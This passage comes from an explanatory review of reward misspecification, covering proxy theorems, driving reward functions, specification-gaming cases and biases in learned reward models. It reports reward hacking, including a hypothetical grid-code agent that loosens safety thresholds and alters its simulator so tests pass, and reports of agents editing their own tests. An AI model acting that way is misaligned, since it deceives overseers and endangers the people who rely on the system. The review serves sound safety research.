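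The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if incomplete proxies are always dangerous in the following sense. For any utility level u and any proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions but omits others, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower if the floor of any one omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to this result extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score in the set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute in that state frees a resource that can be spent on a mentioned one. The new state is possible if the floor is low enough, and it has a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A robot that keeps raising the score must therefore end up outside the set, where utility is below u.

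The theorem covers every proxy that leaves out an attribute, so a designer could weight the J included attributes perfectly and still get the same result. It does not cover proxies that include every attribute with the wrong weights, so it cannot by itself show which error does more harm.

The argument here depends on compactness. Suppose that utility U is the sum of the attributes' levels, and that each unit of any attribute uses one unit of the resource. Taking ten units from one attribute and sharing them among the rest then leaves utility unchanged, even if this is repeated forever, so omitting an attribute would do no harm.

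Omissions become expensive when gains in the mentioned attributes bring less and less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with what they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resource that increase takes. Proposition 1 gives three assumptions that together guarantee compactness: each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute improves and tends towards zero; U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and the resource needed for an extra unit of an attribute never falls below some positive amount.

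These assumptions are fairly ordinary. The additive value functions of decision analysis have separate terms, and each additional unit of many good things brings less benefit. A user presumably benefits less from the tenth hour on an app in a day than from the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with their content recommendation system, whose proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but not diversity or community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. Optimizing the proxy raises true utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

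The loss in this example is modest. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. The proxy's best state has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1. Utility cannot fall without limit because the resource limit applies to a sum of squares, so a strongly negative attribute uses up resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore shows the rise and fall, but not the unlimited loss in Theorem 2.

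### Comparing the two errors in one example

A small invented example, which is not from the paper, shows both errors under strong optimization. There are four attributes, and utility is

U = Σ(1 − e^(−sᵢ)), with Σsᵢ ≤ 0.

Each attribute can add at most 1 to utility as it rises, but it can subtract any amount as it falls. The example meets the assumptions of Proposition 1 because the sensitivity of each attribute is e^(−sᵢ). The best state has all four attributes at zero, where U = 0.

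Now suppose the proxy has the right form but gives the fourth attribute a weight of w instead of 1. The optimizer shifts resources away from that attribute until a further shift would no longer raise the proxy, at s₄ = ¾ ln w. True utility is then 4 − 3w^(1/4) − w^(−3/4). If the proxy omits the attribute, the optimizer keeps shifting resources until the attribute reaches its floor b, and true utility is 4 − 3e^(b/3) − e^(−b).

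| Weight on the fourth attribute | Floor at −1 | Floor at −3 | Floor at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of the true weight | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Half | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| A tenth | −0.87 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| A hundredth | −0.87 | −17.2 | −28.6 |
| Omitted | −0.87 | −17.2 | −145 |

The top rows show the flat maximum again, where an error of a tenth in the weight causes almost no loss. Halving the weight causes a loss of 0.20, regardless of the floor. Giving the attribute a tenth of its correct weight causes a loss of 3.3 for any floor below −1.73, the level at which the optimizer stops by itself. Too much weight does less harm here than too little. The loss is 0.16 when the weight is doubled and 1.5 when it is multiplied by ten.

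When the attribute is omitted, only the floor limits the loss, which is 0.87, 17.2 or 145 depending on the floor and would be larger with a lower one. Even a very small weight sets some limit, because the attribute's contribution to the proxy falls faster and faster as the attribute gets worse.

### How far the difference goes

In the table, small weights can give the same result as omitting the attribute. With a floor of −1, this already happens at a weight of 0.1. With a floor of −5, it happens once the weight is below about 0.0013. As with the job offers, the difference is one of degree until the weight reaches zero. In practice, a designer gains little by adding a forgotten attribute with a weight so small that it has no effect until the damage is already unacceptable.

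The example also understates the harm wrong weights can do, because it assumes that the designer got everything else right, including the curve that makes a falling attribute count more and more. Suppose instead that the proxy includes all four attributes but scores each in proportion to its level, with a weight of 1.1 on the first and 1 on the rest. With floors of −3, the optimizer raises the first attribute to 9 and drives the other three down to −3. True utility is −56, over three times the damage of leaving one attribute out altogether. The proxy's weights are within 10% of each other, and the error is in the functions vᵢ of the additive model, which turn levels into scores. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore be just as dangerous as one that omits an attribute.

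The worst results for omissions depend on three features of the model, one of which is that all the attributes compete for the same resource. If a delivery robot could avoid parked cars without losing any time, it would gain nothing by scratching them. A missing attribute may even improve when it is correlated with an included one, as when a faster route is also quieter.

Theorem 2 guarantees a terrible result only if some unmentioned attribute also has a low enough floor, and it doesn't give a threshold for any real case. A company can survive its coffee budget falling to the floor of zero, but public health or trust in institutions can fall much further.

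Finally, the harm depends on the optimizer continuing for too long. Suppose the fourth attribute in the invented example starts too high, at 1, with the others at −⅓. Utility is then −0.55. A system that ignores the fourth attribute will lower it and raise the others, and true utility improves until all four reach zero. Stopping there would give the best possible result from a proxy with a missing attribute. If the system continues, it undoes the gain and then makes true utility lower than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that either keep the unmentioned attributes fixed or let people revise the proxy during optimization.

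Content recommendation comes fairly close to these conditions. Users have limited attention, the ranking system optimizes a measurable target at enormous scale, and a community's well-being can fall a long way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that optimizing engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. But companies revise their targets, and users who are miserable enough may leave, which reduces advertising revenue. The missing attribute then affects the proxy, though perhaps only after the users who stayed have been harmed.

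Agents that write and run software may be another case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the code for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The reward rises while the risk of a huge blackout grows. The proxy has no term for the safety margin, so the agent can reduce the margin to prevent outages without losing reward. The paper compares this example to reports of agents that changed the tests for their own code.

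### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues study the same danger without dividing the world into attributes. In their model, the designer has a true reward for every outcome, and the agent has a proxy for that reward. The agent knows how the world works and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

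The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent knows nothing about the world or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected result an agent can achieve without this knowledge is called the "contemporary value", and it represents the designer's situation before deploying any AI.

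In the other kind, a highly capable agent knows the world well but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. It may change the world beyond recognition. The best expected result from such a reward is the "primordial value", which Marklund and colleagues take to be much lower. They set a safety threshold between the two, leaving a small margin above the primordial value, and call performance below it catastrophic. Catastrophe in this sense need not mean the end of humanity, only that the designer would have been better off with a robot that did nothing.

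Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here D measures how far the safety threshold is above the primordial value, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For each outcome, a capable agent aiming for it has some chance of bringing it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes as alternatives, rather than just one.

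As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial value with its margin is 0.01, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. Each time a person judges which of two outcomes is better, the designer gets at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic about their coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

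The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would not help predict the reward of a slightly different blackout. No real reward model works like this, because the point of training one is to generalize from the examples that people have judged. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes in the same group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent.

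They answer the objection by saying that grouping doesn't help much if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, because p then stays as small as before. That may hold for narrow groups. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" contains countless different outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If p for that group is close to 1, the bound in the invented example falls from millions of bits to about two. So the bound is a good reason to worry about objectives that have to settle a vast number of unrelated cases, but it doesn't show that human preferences are like that.

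The theorem also treats omissions and wrong weights alike, since in both cases the proxy lacks information about the true reward. An omission probably leaves out more information. Once an attribute has been defined, correcting its weight to within a factor of two takes only a few bits, while defining "community well-being" so that a computer can measure it takes far more. Omissions would therefore also be harder to repair, although the model doesn't show this directly.

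In this account, an agent that acts at random is safe because it's incompetent, and the danger comes from skill. Marklund and colleagues show that an agent with a poor proxy can still do better than the harmless baseline if something limits how hard it optimizes. In their Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' Law", the agent is penalized for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour. If some uninformed courses of action sometimes turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives more than the contemporary value. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but gives no way to find it, and the gain may be tiny.

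Developers already use limits like these. They often penalize a language model during training for moving too far from the starting model, or stop training early. To support limiting capability, Marklund and colleagues also cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who tested more and less capable agents on faulty rewards. Such limits keep today's training well short of the complete optimization in both models, but they also reduce useful performance somewhat.

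Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training, so the deployed model no longer explicitly maximizes the reward, though it may still behave as if it does. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such a model is safe.

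## How often do hand-written reward functions miss an attribute?

Bond and colleagues found that students left out about half of the objectives they later recognized, but that figure is a poor guess at the rate for reward functions. Designers can watch a trained system misbehave and then add what they forgot, which should lower the rate. They also leave out attributes they know about but cannot measure, and they often write on behalf of people they have never met, which should raise the rate.

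### What a count would need

Measuring this rate would require a sample of reward functions written for real tasks, chosen without regard to whether they went wrong. It would also require a fuller account of what each designer wanted, because reading a reward function alone doesn't reveal what it omits. In the student experiments, the master list provided that account. Reward designers could tick the attributes they want on a similar list, ideally before seeing how the trained system behaves.

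The count also needs a rule for telling omission from misweighting. The simplest is that a reward omits an attribute if changing that attribute alone never changes the score. Under this rule, a tiny weight counts as misweighting, even though it can do as much damage as a weight of zero. Stand-ins are harder to classify. If a job seeker's scorecard uses staff turnover to represent good colleagues, and the turnover figure is misleading, one researcher might classify good colleagues as missing and another as badly measured.

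The answer also depends on whether we count attributes or reward functions. Suppose designers care about eight attributes, and each has an independent 10% chance of being left out. Then 10% of the attributes are missing, but 57% of the reward functions lack at least one.

There seems to be no published count of how often hand-written reward functions miss an attribute. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Di Yang Shi and W. Bradley Knox, offers a design procedure, and its examples for a car journey cover time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort. An earlier paper by Knox and others also lists obeying the law and pollution. It would be unfair to count these as omissions, because the shorter list is only an example. A researcher counting missed attributes would have to make that sort of judgment for every reward function in the sample.

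### Ten reward functions for self-driving cars

That earlier paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, comes closest to providing the sample needed to count how often reward functions miss an attribute. Knox and four colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. The 19 included every such paper they could find from the top robotics and machine learning venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward and the rest of the problem.

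Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, one of which looks for missing attributes. Their example is a reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' experience, so the car may learn to accelerate and brake sharply. They treat failing this check as a warning rather than proof of a flaw. They don't report how many of the ten reward functions fail it, but they print all ten and name eight attributes that good driving may involve, so a rough comparison is possible.

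The eight attributes are progress to the destination, driving time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car, including pollution. None of the ten rewards has a term for fuel, wear or pollution. None measures passenger experience directly, though two should make the ride smoother, one by penalizing any acceleration and the other by penalizing large steering angles. Only two penalize running a red light. Two have no penalty for collisions, and one of those is for a racing video game.

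By the simple rule, all ten rewards omit at least one of the eight attributes. This isn't comparable to the students' omission rate, because Bond and colleagues let the students tick the items they cared about on a master list, but nobody asked the ten teams which attributes they cared about. A team testing a learning algorithm in a simulator, where nobody pays for fuel, may not care about fuel. Suitable attributes also vary with the setting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. Official measures of self-driving cars are no more complete. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement (how far a car goes before its autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over), which covers only two of the eight attributes.

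The same ten rewards give much firmer evidence of misweighting. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the rewards allowed this calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. Six of those seven include a penalty for collisions, so the designers had thought of crashes but made the penalty too small compared with the other terms. (The seventh is the racing game.)

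An extreme case is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the teams used. Knox and colleagues report that each metre of progress adds one point, while going from no damage to the maximum subtracts 0.00002 points. The damage penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, although a crash also ends the drive and so forfeits any later reward. Under the simple rule, this counts as misweighting because the reward includes a damage term, even though the term has almost no effect.

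Even the two reward functions that scored the parked car higher were lenient about crashes. The stricter one would still score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States.

Some of these small penalties may be deliberate, because a car that drives badly early in training and is penalized heavily for each crash may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it during training until it reaches its true value. If designers keep penalties low to help learning, the weights in a published reward do not always show how bad they think a crash is.

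At least 13 of the 19 papers also reward ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, rather than outcomes. Decision analysts would call these ways of driving means objectives, because nobody wants them for their own sake. One paper penalizes changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Counting omitted attributes would not reveal this kind of error.

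### What trial and error corrects

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a system on it, and changed the weights or attributes until the system drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

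A published reward is therefore usually a late draft. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already found and fixed them. A count based on published rewards would miss attributes that designers forgot at first and added after watching the system fail, which are the omissions most like those in the student experiments. Neither paper records which attributes designers added late, so early drafts may have had many more gaps than the final versions, or only a few more.

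Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of participants, the best strategy under their values failed the real task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

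Forgetting an attribute cannot explain these failures, because the researchers had supplied both hunger and thirst. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. Quenching thirst is a means objective, because thirst matters in the task only when it prevents eating. The participant rewarded it as though it were a fundamental objective. In the study, 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% commented on how rewards add up over time.

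So people with relevant training often choose bad numbers even for a toy problem where they are given a complete list of attributes. The study can't show whether they would also forget attributes if they wrote the list themselves.

Repeated revision may be better at correcting a reward function's weights than at adding missing attributes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a system on it and revises the function based on the results. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The paper suggests this happened because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly adjusted the weights rather than the structure. If human designers work the same way, an attribute missing from the first draft will often still be missing from the last, but nobody seems to have checked whether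 they do.

The same work found gaps in rewards that come with standard benchmarks. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained systems had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. On another benchmark, a care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate score for the patient's preferences. The main reward either left out force or gave it too little weight.

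It is less clear that the benchmarks' designers wanted a natural gait. Across all the tasks, the two raters agreed fairly closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Anyone compiling a fuller list of what people want from a robot would face the same disagreement.

### Nine faulty rewards made on purpose

Experimenters don't have to find out what designers wanted if they define the true reward themselves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and constructed nine faulty proxies. They then trained systems of different sizes on each proxy and measured how well the systems did on the true reward.

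They sorted the proxies into misweightings, "ontological" errors and scope errors. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time for traffic congestion. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

| Task | Change in the proxy | Class | Lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
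| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
| COVID response | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes |
| COVID response | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes |
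| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes |

One of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, as did three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. These counts do not compare wrong weights with missing attributes, because "ontological" covers several kinds of error. The shooting penalty adds an attribute, and the speed proxy substitutes one measure for another.

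Only the COVID proxy drops a whole attribute and changes nothing else. A simulated policymaker tightens or loosens social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward counts health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy omits political cost. Larger models learned to impose restrictions earlier than smaller models did, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But the public would have faced strict rules when there were few visible signs of an outbreak, and the true reward fell. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxies, the system improved the included attributes and worsened the missing one.

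Two other proxies leave out part of the true objective. One traffic proxy measures speed only near a merge and ignores the rest of the road. In the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's expected cost, made up of hospital visits and insulin, but the proxy counts only the risk to health. Larger models reduced that risk by giving more insulin, but their treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Pan and colleagues define the true reward for a patient who has trouble paying, and a wealthier patient might prefer the proxy.

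The figure for misweighting is less certain than it appears in the table. The table shows no harm from the Riverraid misweighting, but elsewhere in the paper Pan and colleagues report that training longer on a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table may reflect only the tests with larger models. In a separate set of results, one of the researchers labelled systems "problematic" under both traffic misweightings, seven of ten in one case and nine of twelve in the other, but did so by comparing the systems with each other. If all these results count as harm, three of the four misweightings were harmful, the same proportion as for the ontological errors. Even if the table is right that one in four misweightings and three in four ontological errors were harmful, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time if the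 two classes were equally harmful.

Pan and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so these figures can't measure how often designers make each one. Their experiments do suggest why faulty rewards can go unnoticed. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the model reached a certain size, so a designer who tested only smaller models might have seen nothing wrong.

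### Why catalogues of failures can't give a rate

Researchers also collect real cases of specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described a well-known collection in 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-wrote, gathers 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including some useful discoveries. Sixteen of the accounts are new and come from the scientists involved.

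The table classifies five of the failures by the terms of decision analysis.

| Case | What the system did | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, a boat race | Circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, and never finished | Omission: the designers assumed that the score would reflect finishing |
| StarCraft II battles | Let enemy shields recover so that it could damage them again | A means (damage) rewarded in place of the end (winning) |
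| NetHack, a dungeon game | Stayed on the early levels killing monsters | Omission or misweighting |
| Hide-and-seek | "Surfed" on boxes to get into the other team's shelter | Neither: a flaw in the simulated physics |
| Finding NetHack's Oracle | Ate a mold that causes hallucinations, until another monster looked like the Oracle | Neither: the right goal, checked badly |

NetHack shows why counting missing attributes requires a fixed rule for what qualifies as missing. The aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but agents do this too rarely to learn from it. Designers therefore often use the game's score as the reward, which increases for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. One could say that this reward omits the real goal or that it gives too little weight to going deeper, and both descriptions fit what the agents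 did.

In another StarCraft case, agents ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They add that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving, so in this case the same behaviour could be classified either way, depending on the repair.

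Even if every one of these cases were classified correctly, we could not calculate a rate from them, because a collection of failures leaves out the reward functions that worked, and nobody knows how many of those there were. Such collections also favour striking failures. A boat that catches fire while going in circles is more memorable than a car that brakes a little too hard, though the second may be a much more common result of a missing attribute. Misweighting may be especially rare in these collections, because designers who notice that a weight is wrong will probably just change it without reporting it.

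Some flaws also stay hidden until a stronger system finds them. Other researchers had already trained agents on the Oracle task without discovering the hallucination trick, so a catalogue of the flaws those agents exposed would not have included it.

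## Do reward models learned from human comparisons miss attributes too?

A designer who writes a reward function by hand has to think of every attribute that goes into it. Raters, the people who compare a language model's answers, only pick one of two answers and never list their objectives, so they can't leave an objective off a list. A reward model trained on their choices might even pick up attributes that none of them could have named.

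The student experiments give this hope some support. Bond and colleagues' students ticked about twice as many objectives on a master list as they had listed themselves, and reading two answers may jog a rater's memory in much the same way. Somebody who would never list "doesn't talk down to me" can still reject a condescending answer. People also often find it easier to state a preference than to give a numerical score or a demonstration, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

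Raters' choices reflect attributes that a designer would probably not have listed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven datasets of human comparisons for such attributes without deciding in advance what to look for. In one dataset, recommending off-the-beaten-path options made an answer 7 percentage points less likely to win.

A reward model can learn about an attribute from a rater's choice between two answers only if the answers differ in that attribute, the rater notices the difference, and the model can detect it.

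### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A. If both answers have the same reward, each wins half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

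Only differences in reward affect the probabilities. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) raises another problem, which is that a choice doesn't come with a reason. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one too, we can't tell from the choices which attribute decided them, as with colleagues and location in the job example.

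### What the choices do not reveal

If the two answers in each pair either both take a secular view or both take a traditional one, the raters' choices cannot show which view they prefer, even if they care a great deal about the difference. Movva and colleagues call the attributes that do vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences".

Researchers found that the attributes on which answers differ depend heavily on how developers produced the answers. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, raters followed the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and on subjects such as abortion they differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed in content, such as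 whether they discussed the environment or sounded optimistic. A reward model trained only on PRISM would have had less chance to learn what people think about such content.

Tien and colleagues show how much harm gaps in the data can do even with ideal raters. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. A program generated the comparisons from a known true reward, and the models received all the information needed to work out that reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

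| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth. The two are nearly the same in the recorded attempts, but the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reward did include the spoon's position, but scored it wrongly.

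Some attributes are not visible in either answer. A rater can't see whether a diet plan will still suit the user in six months, so they will judge the plan by how sensible it sounds.

### When an omission looks like a wrong weight

Statisticians have a formula for what happens to the remaining weights when an attribute is missing. Suppose people value clarity and accuracy equally, so that the true value of an answer is

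v = x₁ + x₂

where x₁ is clarity and x₂ is accuracy. Both have a variance of 1, and c is the covariance between them. Someone who cannot measure accuracy fits a straight line that predicts value from clarity alone. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, the error in the fitted weight is the product of two numbers. One is the missing attribute's true weight, which is 1. The other is how much the missing attribute rises, on average, with each unit of the included one, which here is c. So

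fitted weight on clarity = 1 + c

If clear answers also tend to be accurate, with a covariance of 0.5, clarity gets a weight of 1.5. Clarity would look overweighted to someone inspecting this reward, but reducing its weight to 1 would not solve the problem because the reward would still omit accuracy.

The weight of 1.5 is the best available prediction as long as the covariance stays at 0.5, but optimization can change the covariance. A system rewarded only for clarity may start to leave out awkward qualifications, and each extra unit of clarity might then come with half a unit less accuracy. The covariance would then be −0.5, and a unit of clarity would add only 0.5 to true value. The reward would still rise by 1.5, three times as much.

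The formula holds only approximately for comparison data. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* explains that leaving an attribute out of such a regression shrinks the other weights towards zero, even if the attributes are uncorrelated. If the differences between pairs of answers are normally distributed with the variances and covariance above, clarity gets a weight of about 1.3 rather than 1.5. According to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, the difference between the weights with and without an attribute combines this shrinkage with the bias from correlation.

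A neural network also takes the whole text as input, so no one can leave out accuracy by forgetting to list it as an attribute. But if the network cannot determine from the text whether an answer is accurate, it will rely on whatever correlates with accuracy in the training data.

### How researchers test what a reward model rewards

One method is regression, in which researchers measure named attributes of many answers and check which of them predict the raters' choices or the model's scores. Movva and colleagues used software to find 32 attributes in each dataset and a language model to describe them. They then estimated how much an answer's chance of winning varied with each attribute, for answers of equal length. Such a regression shows that an attribute is correlated with winning, but not that it caused the win. A reward model can learn from the correlation either way.

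The other method changes one attribute of an answer and compares the scores before and after. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add, for example, technical jargon, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should affect both. *RewardExplainer* (2026) accepts an explanation of a model's scores only if edits in both directions change the scores as the explanation predicts.

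Both methods have the same weakness as the master list in the student experiments, because they test only attributes that a person or program has named. On average, the attributes that Movva and colleagues found gave 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest of what the reward models had learned remains unnamed. None of this work estimates what share of the attributes people care about is missing from a reward model, so there is no figure to compare with the roughly half that students missed.

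### Attributes that seem to be missing

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined the ratings that reward models learn from. They had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the errors to predict these ratings.

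Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors, and details that contradicted the request, lowered it much less. These errors did have an effect, so this is a misweighting. The true weight of factual errors may be larger than the estimate, because crowdworkers agreed less about which texts contained them (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained refusals (0.94), and noise in a measurement usually shrinks its estimated weight. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect on the ratings, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, which is too few to tell whether the raters cared about them.

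A second experiment comes closer to showing an omission. Hidden instructions made the language models write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers had missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts. An error that a rater doesn't notice can't lower the rating, so a reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would miss it too. Assertive texts also received higher ratings overall (a correlation of 0.68). The tests used models from 2023, and unaided raters may find newer models' mistakes even harder to spot.

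Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found what looks like a plain omission in one of five reward models. For each of many school maths problems, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. The oldest reward model, which uses the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance at picking the short correct answers over the wrong ones, but it picked the padded correct answers much more often. On these problems, it apparently rewarded length but not correctness.

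Reward models may also ignore the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models to pick the best of several solutions to maths problems. One reward model, choosing among 16 solutions per problem, averaged 66.5% accuracy across four sets of problems, compared with 64.4% without a reward model. When they deleted the question from its input, accuracy was still 66.1%.

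However, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores a good deal, so the reward model made some use of the question. All 16 solutions were attempts at the right problem, and solutions often repeat the important details, so the question may have added little information. These models also learned from labels marking solutions correct or incorrect, not from human comparisons. The result shows that a reward model can do well on a test without using an attribute that would matter elsewhere, but it can't show that comparisons cause this.

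### Attributes with the wrong weight

The weight on length is one of the best-documented faults in reward models. Developers noticed years ago that many reward models gave long answers too much credit, and they selected training data to prevent it. In the maths test, several newer reward models made the opposite error, penalizing long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. These models could usually identify the correct answer when it was short, so the fault was too much weight on length rather than the omission of correctness.

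Reward models can also give too much weight to agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The best of the five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and the worst 63%. Each model had scored the correct answer highest without that message, so correctness was part of its reward, but agreement sometimes outweighed it.

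Fein and colleagues tried to stop the reward models from rewarding agreement by deleting the part of the network's internal signal that represented it. The same method worked fairly well for length, but for agreement it also reduced the reward for agreeing with users who were right. No single weight on agreement would be correct, because the value of agreeing depends on whether the user is right.

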